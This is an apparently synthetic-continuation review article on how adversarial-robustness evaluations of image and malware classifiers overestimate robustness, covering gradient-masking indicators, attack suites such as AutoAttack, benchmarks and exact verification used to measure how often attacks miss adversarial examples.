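Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed without proof that their defences were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defences within the perturbation budget each paper had set. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks reduced robust accuracy to between 0 and 9 per cent for six of these and to 55 per cent for the seventh. Some of the six were tested without the adversarial training that their designers had added. The remaining two of the nine, both forms of adversarial training, kept 47 and 15 per cent.

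Carlini and colleagues published their testing guidelines a year later, but the errors continued. Pintor and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after the guidelines. Some of the mistakes were basic, such as running PGD for only 7 steps in one evaluation and 10 in another. The 2018 count is the better guide to how common such errors were, because it covers every paper at the conference that met the criteria. Experts had to study each defence individually to make these corrections, and Pintor and colleagues wanted to turn part of that work into a procedure that other testers could follow.

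### The order of checks and repairs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the attack, its settings and the inputs.
2. Compute I₁ (missing gradients) and I₂ (unstable loss) on ten random inputs. If I₁ triggers, substitute a usable derivative with BPDA. If I₂ triggers, average over random changes with EoT.
3. Run the attack on all the inputs.
4. Compute I₃ (silent success), I₄ (incomplete optimisation) and I₅ (transfer failure). The matching repairs are to return the best point on the path, to use more or larger steps, and to attack a surrogate and loss that include every part of the defence. Rerun the attack on the affected inputs.
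5. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators triggers, compute I₆ by attacking ten inputs without a budget. If that fails too, change the loss.

The loss check comes first because a run that follows useless gradients is wasted on every input and can make the later checks misleading. Pintor and colleagues do not trust the convergence measure D on models that trigger I₂, since a search can converge on a rugged surface without finding anything useful. They still report I₄ for those models in their main results.

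The checks run automatically, but some of the repairs need the tester's input. A wrapper can fix silent success in any attack. For BPDA, the tester has to supply a stand-in for the faulty component, and for EoT, the tester has to choose which random changes to use. Pintor and colleagues concede that the repairs for I₅ and I₆ are hard to automate, because the tester has to design a new loss or surrogate. When I₅ triggers, the tester knows that the attack ignored part of the defence, but still has to work out how to attack that part.

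### Seven defences, four attacks

The main experiment applied this procedure to seven published defences, with 100 test inputs for each. Five appeared in earlier sections, and the other two try to detect adversarial examples. A detector by Yu and colleagues measures how much the model's decision changes near an image. Deep neural rejection, by Sotgiu and colleagues, adds a class for rejected images and assigns images to it using support vector machines trained on a network's internal features.

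Pintor and colleagues repeated each defence's original attack, ran APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss, and then ran a repaired attack. The last four columns give robust accuracy:

| Defence | Triggered by the original attack | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | I₁, I₆ | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | I₂, I₃, I₄, I₆ | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
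| Random input transformations | I₂, I₃, I₄ | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | I₄, I₆ | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Yu's detector | I₄, I₅, I₆ | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, attacked directly | I₁ | 85% | – | – | 1% |
| JPEG compression, attacked by transfer | I₅ | 74% | 51% | 70% | – |
| Deep neural rejection | I₄, I₆ | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

These figures put a lower bound on each original attack's miss rate β. If a is the robust accuracy under the original attack and b is the lowest robust accuracy for the same defence, β is at least (a − b)/(1 − b). The bound is 0.95 for distillation, 0.48 for the ensemble and 0.32 for random input transformations. It is between 0.64 and 0.77 for the other four defences, counting the transfer attack on JPEG compression. If half the inputs had no adversarial example, the original attack's failure on an input to the distillation defence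 would raise the probability that the input is robust from 0.50 to at most 0.51.

Three evaluations used an ordinary attack with faulty settings or code. The attack on the ensemble needed 100 steps instead of 10. The attack on Yu's detector needed 100 steps instead of 50, and its PGD had to keep only the sign of each derivative. For deep neural rejection, Pintor and colleagues increased the number of steps and changed the loss, because the original attack sometimes got stuck in the rejection class.

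In the k-winners-take-all evaluation, I₃ triggered on 23 per cent of the inputs. Because the model is deterministic, returning the best point on each path would have lowered robust accuracy from 67 to 44 per cent without further search. The rest of the fall, to 9 per cent, came from averaging the gradients and running more steps. After these repairs, I₄ still triggered on 6 per cent of inputs, and I₆ on two out of ten. Pintor and colleagues conclude that further steps or more smoothing would find more adversarial examples.

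The same subtraction doesn't work for random input transformations. I₃ triggered on 33 per cent of inputs, although robust accuracy was only 32 per cent. I₃ can trigger only when the attack fails, so at least one input must have counted as a failed attack for I₃ and a successful one for robust accuracy. This can happen if the random model gives different answers for the same point. The repaired attack averaged over 200 random samples and reduced robust accuracy to zero.

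The JPEG defence was a harder target than compression alone because Pintor and colleagues added a reverse sigmoid layer, a separate defence against model theft that also makes gradients misleading. The repaired attack used BPDA for both components and sought high confidence in the wrong class. The main results give a robust accuracy of 74 per cent against the transferred DeepFool attack, whereas the appendix gives 85. It is also unclear what the I₅ percentages are percentages of. They are 78, 62 and 85 for the three transfer attacks, higher than the robust accuracies of 74, 51 and 70. Only inputs that survive the attack can trigger I₅, so these can't be percentages of all 100 inputs.

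The distillation comparison has a smaller uncertainty. The main text gives a budget of 0.5 for models trained on MNIST, but the appendix gives 0.3 for the original attack. If the repaired attack used the larger budget, part of the fall in robust accuracy from 95 to 1 per cent comes from allowing larger changes. The budget can't explain the whole fall, because APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 99 per cent in the same experiment.

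### What the indicators added to APGD

A tester who ran both versions of APGD and kept the better result would have come within two percentage points of the repaired attack's robust accuracy on distillation, the ensemble, Yu's detector and deep neural rejection. APGD did slightly better than the repaired attack on two of these. The indicators were most useful for the other three defences, where the better APGD run left robust accuracies of 28, 12 and 51 per cent, compared with 9, 0 and 1 per cent for the repaired attacks. I₂ triggered on both APGD runs against k-winners-take-all and random input transformations, and I₅ triggered on both transfers to the JPEG defence. The tester would have known that the APGD figures were unreliable and which repair to try.

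Neither loss was reliable by itself. Cross-entropy failed on distillation because of the same vanishing gradients that had made the original attack fail. DLR failed on deep neural rejection because it divides by a difference between the model's highest scores. The defence's support vector machines give nearly equal, low scores to images unlike the training data, so the denominator becomes tiny and the loss saturates. Pintor and colleagues found this by inspecting the model's outputs after I₆ triggered on two of ten inputs.

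The experiment contains 31 attack runs, including two on models that Pintor and colleagues selected as examples of sound evaluation. In 17 runs, robust accuracy was more than two points above the lowest known figure for the same model. At least one indicator triggered in all 17 of those runs and in five of the other 14.

### Sound evaluations, malware and audio

The two examples of sound evaluation were an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, both attacked with 100 steps of PGD. No indicator triggered for either network. Robust accuracy was 0 per cent for the undefended network and 48 per cent for the adversarially trained one. Because the attack on the undefended network never failed, only the adversarially trained network tests whether the indicators avoid triggering when a failed attack can be trusted to some degree. RobustBench reports a similar robust accuracy for the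 adversarially trained network, which supports the indicators' result.

The calibration data cast some doubt on the claim that nothing triggered. On the undefended network, D averaged 0.00279 over ten inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.00778. If D had stayed below its threshold of 0.01 on all ten, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.005, so I₄ must have triggered at least once. This false alarm is harmless because the attack had already fooled the network, but it shows that I₄ can trigger even when the search has finished.

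For random input transformations, whose mean D already didn't fit a ten-step attack, the calibration data conflict with the main results. A mean of 0.00623 and a standard deviation of 0.01869 are exactly what one input at 0.0623 and nine at zero would produce. I₄ would then trigger on 10 per cent of inputs, but the main results give 90 per cent. The two sets of inputs differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

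Pintor and colleagues also applied the indicators outside image classification, to an attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware from a program's bytes. The attack alters the program's file structure without changing what the program does. MalConv still detected 26 of 100 malicious programs after the attack. I₁ triggered, and I₆ triggered on three of ten programs. I₃ triggered on 12 per cent of programs, so returning the best point would lower robust accuracy to at most 14 per cent. They recommend this repair and a substitute derivative for the final sigmoid, but they do not report a repaired attack.

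Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on a small audio network that recognised the words "up", "down", "left" and "right" with 99 per cent accuracy. They altered the spectrograms with 200 steps of PGD and converted them back into sound. The network misclassified every resulting example, and no indicator triggered. A tester can therefore compute the indicators for audio, but this test included no failed attack on which to try them.

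The Android test is more useful because the attack failed on many inputs. Drebin, an older malware detector, is a linear classifier, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The attacker could only add objects to an app. The detector still caught 58 per cent of the malicious apps after five additions, but none after 25. No indicator triggered in either case. Because the score is linear, the attacker can pick the five additions with the most favourable weights, so a correctly run search should almost never miss an adversarial example that exists within that limit.

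### How much the experiment supports the indicators

Pintor and colleagues say they chose six of the seven defences because earlier work had shown their evaluations to be wrong. They wanted to show that the indicators would have identified those errors. But unlike a tester facing a new defence, who has only the indicators as a guide, they also knew from the published attacks which repairs would work. EoT was already the standard way to handle randomness, and Tramèr and colleagues had already run the ensemble attack for 100 steps.

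Deep neural rejection is the only defence here whose vulnerability had not been reported before. Four of its seven designers, including Sotgiu, also co-wrote the indicators paper, so they were correcting their own evaluation. The correction reduced robust accuracy from 75 to 3 per cent. This is the experiment's best evidence that the procedure can expose an unknown error, although the designers' familiarity with the defence must have helped.

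The detection of all 17 flawed runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pintor and colleagues set the thresholds for V and D on the same models. Several runs attacked the same defence and shared the same fault, so the 17 runs are not independent tests. Most importantly, every flaw in the sample was already known when they designed the indicators. Measuring how often the indicators miss a problem would require applying them to new defences and recording the results before anyone tried stronger attacks.

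### Passing the older checklist

Before the indicators, researchers often relied on five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues. Each is a result that should not occur if the gradients are useful:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack without a perturbation budget fails on some inputs.
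- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the attack's success.

The third sign is the same test as I₆. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the signs might not cover every case of masked gradients, but researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as evidence that a defence was sound. *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), for example, uses three of these checks to argue that its defence does not rely on gradient obfuscation. It makes the comparison without gradient access by transferring adversarial examples from other networks, and the defended model classifies 81.6 to 91.5 per cent of them correctly. A defence can pass this check fairly easily, because examples optimised on another network may transfer badly.

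In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that had passed all five checks. It adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns during training how much to add. Its designers combine it with adversarial training, so the question is whether the noise adds any robustness beyond that of adversarial training alone.

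Popovic and colleagues trained versions with and without noise on 100 classes of photographs from ImageNet. They attacked both with ten steps of PGD and five random restarts. For the noisy networks, they repeated the attack with EoT, averaging each gradient over 25 samples of the noise. The table gives robust accuracy for a residual network with one learned noise level per layer:

| Budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EoT |
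|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seems to add about 5 and 10 points of robustness under ordinary PGD. With averaged gradients, the noisy networks do worse than those without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy models in all, including vision transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The noise raised robust accuracy under PGD and lowered it under PGD with EoT in every model.

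The averaged attack used 25 gradient computations per step, compared with one for the networks without noise. A longer attack on those networks might have lowered their robust accuracy too, so the comparison slightly disadvantages the noisy models, but it still shows that ordinary PGD overestimated their robustness. The model in the table classified 82.02 per cent of clean images correctly, so at a budget of 4/255 ordinary PGD missed at least (60.60 − 44.50)/(82.02 − 44.50), or 43 per cent, of the vulnerable images, ignoring chance errors by the random model.

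The checklist doesn't detect this because the noise weakens the gradients without making them useless. Each noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, and successive steps average out some of the error. Iterative attacks therefore remain stronger than single-step ones, as the first check requires. In Popovic and colleagues' results at the smaller budget, robust accuracy was 77.60 per cent under single-step FGSM and 70.26 per cent under PGD. The five signs are good at identifying attacks that have broken down, but this attack still worked, even though it missed over two-fifths of its targets.

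Popovic and colleagues did not run the other checks themselves. They cite the pass reported in the defence's original paper, but they trained new networks for their experiment, so the evidence that these models pass all five is indirect. They also did not compute V. A noisy network's loss changes with each evaluation, so I₂ might trigger, but only if the relative change reaches 10 per cent. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EoT to the checklist but warn that even this may not cover every case.

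### Running several attacks together

A tester can also reduce the miss rate by running attacks with different weaknesses and counting an input as robust only if all of them fail. AutoAttack, the most widely used suite of this kind, contains APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with DLR, FAB and the gradient-free Square Attack. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

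Combining attacks guards against some of the failures in the seven-defence experiment. APGD with the cross-entropy loss failed on distillation but succeeded on Yu's detector, and APGD with the DLR loss did the reverse. But attacks in a suite can share a weakness. Both versions of APGD followed single, unaveraged gradients on k-winners-take-all, and both ignored the compression in the JPEG defence. Pintor and colleagues ran only these two parts of AutoAttack, so their results do not show how well the full suite would have done.

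AutoAttack now displays warnings when it encounters problems such as randomness or zero gradients. Pintor and colleagues say their indicators inspired these warnings. RobustBench has added a flag that automates Athalye and colleagues' second warning sign. It marks an evaluation as potentially flawed if Square Attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than both versions of APGD and FAB.

The RobustBench flag can only reveal masking that Square Attack gets around. For example, suppose 60 per cent of a model's correctly classified images have adversarial examples, but masking limits the gradient-based attacks to finding them for 20 per cent, and Square Attack finds them for 15 per cent. The flag stays off although the suite has missed most of the vulnerable images. Pintor and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, noting that searching without gradients is harder and requires more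 computation. They see an advantage in checks that examine the gradient-based search directly.

AutoAttack greatly overestimated the robustness of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence, a recent example of what a fixed suite can miss. Two of the changes that exposed the error, averaging over the model's randomness and attacking a different surrogate, correspond to the repairs for I₂ and I₅. More gradient-based attacks on the unaltered model would probably not have been enough, because they would have followed the same masked gradients.

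Yao and colleagues' Adaptive AutoAttack automatically searches for a suitable attack by trying different settings and loss functions for each defence. Pintor and colleagues report that it beats AutoAttack "by some margin" but takes much more computation. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Guo and colleagues' attack addresses cases where the gradient of one term in the loss overwhelms that of another and steers the search in a poor direction. A defence can cause this problem without zero gradients or an unstable loss, so it may trigger neither I₁ nor I₂.

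### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's miss rate also depends on the library, because libraries implement the same algorithm differently. AttackBench (Cinà et al., 2025) compares 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It limits each attack to the same number of queries, counting both model evaluations and gradient computations. It keeps the best perturbation found within that limit, so an attack that steps past an adversarial example still gets credit for it.

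AttackBench scores attacks over a range of perturbation budgets ε, because an attack may do well at one budget and badly at another. It plots robust accuracy against ε for every attack and takes the lowest value at each budget as the best known result. An attack's score, called optimality, depends on the area between its curve and this lowest curve. Suppose the lowest curve is at 60 per cent for ε = 4/255 and 30 per cent for ε = 8/255, and one attack reduces robust accuracy only to 65 and 45 per cent. The gaps of 5 and 15 points increase the area and lower the attack's score. An attack that matches the best known result at every budget scores 1. Cinà and colleagues average each attack's scores over models to rank the attacks.

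APGD was among the best attacks on both datasets, but its score depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9 per cent in the AdvLib library and 26 per cent in ART. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. They also found attacks that crashed under certain conditions and bugs in how some libraries indexed the class labels. Because the implementation can change the result substantially, a paper that reports a failed APGD attack is incomplete if it doesn't name the one it used.

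DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, ran several attacks against a wide range of defences, but Pintor and colleagues recount that Carlini found implementation errors and badly configured attacks in it. A standard suite makes results comparable, but it also repeats any error in its code on every model it tests.

Subtracting an attack's optimality from one does not give its miss rate, because optimality is measured against the best known curve. That curve comes from the attacks in the benchmark, so it lies at or above the true robust accuracy, and if every attack missed the same adversarial examples, none would lose points. The scores also come from only nine networks and may not apply to a defence that masks its gradients. They are most useful for rejecting a poor attack implementation before a tester relies on its failure to find adversarial examples.

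### Auto-ART

Talluri's Auto-ART, which contains more than 50 attacks, is a recent attempt to automate the whole evaluation. It first checks the model for gradient masking. If the check raises a warning, it marks the evaluation as unreliable and changes the weights it uses to choose attacks. It then attacks the model with perturbations bounded in several norms and with other changes, such as spatial distortion, and produces reports for regulators. It doesn't design a new surrogate or loss for the defence, a step that Pintor and colleagues found hard to automate.

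The program's main masking signal, FOSC, is the average size of the loss gradient over the test inputs. A value above 0.1 counts as a sign of masking. A second signal compares attacks with and without gradient access, and a third measures how sensitive the gradient is to noise. The program flags a model when at least two of the three signals exceed their thresholds.

FOSC as Talluri defines it can't detect the simplest form of masking, because a distilled network whose cross-entropy gradient is zero has a FOSC of 0, the best possible score. Multiplying a loss by ten also multiplies FOSC by ten, even though PGD with the sign operation would take the same steps. The noise signal seems unlikely to help with distillation, because noise doesn't change a gradient that stays at zero. The program would then have at most one of the two signals it needs.

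Auto-ART detected masking in 11 of 12 set-ups where Talluri knew it to be present. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 62 to nearly 100 per cent. The abstract instead claims that the program correctly identifies masking "in 92% of flagged configurations", which would mean that 92 per cent of its warnings are right. The paper does not list the 12 set-ups or give a false-alarm rate, so the share of correct warnings is unknown.

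Talluri also chose the FOSC threshold so that the program would detect at least 92 per cent of those same set-ups, which partly explains the reported rate. The seven-defence experiment has a similar weakness, but Pintor and colleagues at least name their models and publish results for each attack.

In a second test, Talluri computed FOSC for ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Two exceeded the threshold, with values of 0.11 and 0.14. They also had the lowest robust accuracies under AutoAttack, 60.27 and 43.21 per cent, which Talluri treats as consistent with unreliable gradients. But gradient masking would make a model look more robust than it is, so low robust accuracy is not evidence of masking. Larger gradients could mean that the loss rises faster and the model is easier to attack. Confirming the warnings would require a stronger attack that lowers the robust accuracy of these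 two models by more than that of the other eight.

The timing results are inconsistent too. Talluri reports that the initial screening is about 30 times as fast as AutoAttack, but the paper lists 14.9 seconds for screening and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest network, which makes screening about 360 times as fast. Talluri acknowledges that all the tests used CIFAR-10 models and that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data.

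In Auto-ART, Talluri also tested each model under several norms and took its worst result. Robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower than under the ℓ∞ norm alone. An image can have no adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget and still have one within an ℓ1 budget, so this drop does not mean that the ℓ∞ attacks missed any adversarial examples.

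## How often attacks miss: comparison with exact verification

Comparing attacks can't reveal the adversarial examples that all of them missed, so measuring the miss rate β requires a method that gives the right answer for every input. Exact verification can do this for small networks and networks trained to be easy to verify, and several research groups have compared it with ordinary attacks on the same inputs.

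### How a verifier covers every case

Most exact verifiers work on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU with input z outputs max(z, 0). It is on when z is positive and off otherwise. For each combination of on and off units, the network is a linear function of the image, and linear programming finds its lowest margin within the budget. A proof of robustness has to cover every combination that can occur within the budget.

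The one-dimensional example from the first section is a network with one such unit. Its margin is 1 − 20 max(x − 0.6, 0), and PGD got stuck at x = 0.5 because the gradient there is zero. The flat gradient doesn't affect a verifier, which treats the unit's two states as separate cases. When the unit is off, x lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and the margin is 1. When it is on, x lies between 0.6 and 0.7 and the margin falls to −1 at x = 0.7, so that point is an adversarial example. With a budget of 0.05 instead of 0.2, x could not exceed 0.55, so the unit would always be off and the constant margin of 1 would prove robustness.

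Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give this task to a mixed-integer solver, software for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU has output y and its input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. They add a variable a, equal to 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four constraints:

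y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. The solver then searches for an allowed image that gives some other class a higher logit than the true class. If it proves that no such image exists, the input is robust.

With 121 undetermined units, there are about 10³⁶ on/off combinations, too many to check one by one. Branch and bound discards most of them in groups. For example, suppose the margin is 0.25 − max(x − 0.5, 0) − max(0.5 − x, 0), with x = 0.5 at the start and a budget of 0.2. Each unit can output at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. This bound is too loose to rule out an adversarial example, because it allows both units to be on at once, which is impossible. The verifier then splits on the first unit. If that unit is on, the second is off, and if it is off,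 only the second can lower the margin. The margin is at least 0.05 in both cases, so no adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier would stop at a loose bound like the first one and leave the input undecided.

Verification time depends less on the number of ReLUs in a network than on how many can change state within the perturbation budget. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs. The first was trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss. On average, 121 of its ReLUs could change state, and verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The second was adversarially trained, 546 of its ReLUs could change state, and verification took 136 seconds per image. A network with only 500 ReLUs, of which 298 could change state, took 312 seconds per image, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16 per cent of images. Setting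 the smallest 80 per cent of that network's first-layer weights and 25 per cent of its second-layer weights to zero cut the time-outs to 3 per cent and raised the test error by only 0.04 points.

Exact verification also takes more computation when the attacker's budget is larger, because more units can change state. This is also true when the budget limits the number of altered pixels. With time limits of half an hour to an hour, *FocusBranch* (2026) verified 99.8 per cent of candidate inputs when the attacker could change three pixels, but 86.6 per cent when the attacker could change five.

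### Bracketing the true robustness

A verifier with a time limit leaves some inputs undecided, but combining it with an attack still bounds the share of inputs that are robust. Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly. An attack finds adversarial examples for 12, a verifier proves 80 robust, and the verifier runs out of time on the other 8. Between 80 and 88 per cent of these inputs are then robust. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) describes the same interval, with the verified share as the lower end and the accuracy under attack as the upper end.

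These counts also bound the miss rate. It is 0 if all 8 undecided inputs are robust and 40 per cent (8 out of 20) if all 8 have adversarial examples. When the verifier decides every input, the miss rate is known exactly.

### PGD on fully verified networks

Tjeng and colleagues provide the most direct measurement. They ran PGD and their verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, and in five of their 11 comparisons the verifier determined whether an adversarial example existed for every image. Their error rates include images the network gets wrong without an attack, so calculating PGD's miss rate requires subtracting those images. On the first network below, 4.38 − 1.89 = 2.49 per cent of images were classified correctly but had an adversarial example. PGD failed to find one for 4.38 − 4.11 = 0.27 per cent of images, so its miss rate was 0.27/2.49, or 10.8 per cent.

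| MNIST network | Budget ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | PGD's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 10.8% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12.4% |
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.7% |
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21.5% |
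| Convolutional, provable training | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 42.7% |

In the other six comparisons, the verifier left some images undecided, so the miss rate is known only as a range. It was 15 to 18 per cent for a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, and 18 to 23 per cent for a residual network at 8/255. For the adversarially trained network that took 136 seconds per image, it was 3 to 50 per cent, too wide a range to be of much use.

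The first row shows that an accurate estimate of robust accuracy doesn't require a low miss rate. PGD missed 27 of the 249 vulnerable images but overstated robust accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, because few images were vulnerable. For a single image, a failure of this attack multiplies the odds of robustness by about 9, compared with only 2.3 in the last row.

Tjeng and colleagues also grouped the vulnerable images by distance to the nearest adversarial example and ran PGD on each image from one random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when that distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distance approached ε. Their explanation is that a run succeeds only if the gradient leads from its starting point to an adversarial example. If the nearest one is at distance 0.39 and ε is 0.4, there may be few such starting points.

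Robust training is meant to push adversarial examples beyond the budget. Some may remain just inside it, at the distances where PGD does worst, which may partly explain the high miss rates. But PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger budgets when the adversarial examples were at the same distance from the image, so distance can't be the only cause. The attack may also have been weak. Tjeng and colleagues don't say how many PGD steps they used to measure the error rates, and more restarts or a better attack such as APGD might have found some of the missed examples.

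### Distances to the nearest adversarial example

Other studies compare distances instead of counting failures at a fixed budget. Let d be the true distance to the nearest adversarial example and D the distance to the one the attack found. At a budget ε, the attack misses if d ≤ ε but D > ε.

The miss rate depends on how the true distances d are distributed, as well as on the average excess of D over d. If D is always 10 per cent larger than d, the attack misses the inputs whose true distance is between 0.91ε and ε. The miss rate is then 9 per cent if the distances of vulnerable inputs are spread evenly from 0 to ε, but 50 per cent if half of those inputs lie in that band.

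*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared an attack with exact verification on a network with 72 hidden units. For each of ten MNIST images, the Carlini–Wagner attack looked for small perturbations that would make the network classify the image as each of the nine wrong digits. The verifier Reluplex then tested smaller and smaller distances to locate the minimum to within 0.001. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained version.

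In the cases where verification finished, the verifier found adversarial examples that were on average 11.6 per cent closer to the input than the attack's, on both networks. The mean distances were 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the true minimum on the ordinary network, and 0.211 and 0.193 on the other. If the distances were evenly spread, the attack would miss 10 to 12 per cent of vulnerable cases. This estimate is for attacks that target one chosen label. An attack that accepts any wrong label misses a vulnerable input only if it fails for every wrong label reachable within the budget.

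However, when the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for the others too. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minima were 21 to 47 per cent better than the attack's results. In the worst cases, the gradient initially led away from the nearest adversarial example. Taking random steps before the descent didn't help much, but taking a small step towards the known nearest example did. Several failed restarts may therefore add little evidence beyond the first failure.

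Carlini and colleagues used the same distances to check whether adversarial training works. In the 35 cases that the verifier finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean true distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The mean distance found by the attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. Relying on the attack alone would have led to nearly the same estimate of the average improvement, though the true distance became smaller in seven of the 35 cases.

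Marro and Lombardi (2023) found a smaller excess in a larger study, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*. They attacked about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine small networks per dataset. They ran seven methods, including PGD, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example found. They computed the true distances with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier. On average, the attacks' distances exceeded the true ones by 4.1 per cent on MNIST and 2.2 per cent on CIFAR-10. If the distances were evenly spread, the miss rates would be about 3.9 and 2.2 per cent.

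Those averages leave out the cases in which the verifier didn't reach the exact minimum, about 12 per cent on MNIST and 16 per cent on CIFAR-10. If those cases are also harder to attack, the true average excess is larger. Marro and Lombardi also report a nearly perfect linear relationship between the attack distance and the true distance (R² above 0.99), so a tester could use the attack distance to estimate the true distance on similar networks, though not to prove it.

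AutoAttack left larger gaps on other MNIST networks. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) started from the smallest perturbation AutoAttack had found and used a verifier to search for a smaller one, lowering the limit on perturbation size by 2 per cent each time. Across three networks, with 40 correctly classified images for each, the verifier found a smaller perturbation in 53 per cent of the 120 cases. The reduction averaged 26 per cent and reached at most 58 per cent. These figures may understate the gap, because the search considered only the wrong label that AutoAttack had reached and stopped after 30 minutes if it had no proof.

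### Certified and attacked accuracy today

The annual neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, measures how far verifiers have progressed since those early experiments. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 13 tools. The competition ranks tools by the number of problems they solve, so the rankings don't show how often attacks miss adversarial examples.

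One of the 2026 benchmarks does allow a bracket for modern networks. Its designer trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and ran α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Adding the undecided images to the certified accuracy gives the highest possible robust accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
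|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

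At 2/255, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network's range extends above the standard network's, so the wide network could be more robust and merely harder to verify.

The results limit the miss rate of the whole procedure, but they give no miss rate for an attack alone because they don't separate the adversarial examples that an attack would have found from those that needed the verifier's search. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the procedure found adversarial examples for 57.19 − 36.83 = 20.36 per cent of images and left 1.34 per cent undecided. If every undecided image had an adversarial example too, the procedure would have missed 1.34/21.70, or 6 per cent. At 2/255, the limits are 38 per cent for the standard network and 57 per cent for the wide one.

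Networks evaluated only by attack have much higher scores. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 27 to 64 per cent under AutoAttack for robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The best is 28.5 points above the certified 35.49 per cent, but the two figures come from different models, so the difference does not measure how many adversarial examples AutoAttack missed. The certified network classifies only 57 per cent of images correctly without an attack, so training for provable robustness must account for part of the gap. It is unknown how much of the 64 per cent would survive exact verification.

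Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. One tool had 955 such answers and α,β-CROWN had one. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case in which the verifier Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. The organisers later traced this result to a problem with an external solver.

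Rounding can make it unclear whether an adversarial example exists. Verification theory usually assumes exact real numbers, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, so an input very close to the decision boundary may be adversarial on one system and not on another. The 2026 organisers checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in the output, they didn't penalise the tool that produced it, but they also didn't count it against another tool's proof. A tester who uses verification to measure β should report such borderline cases separately.

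### What carries over to a new defence

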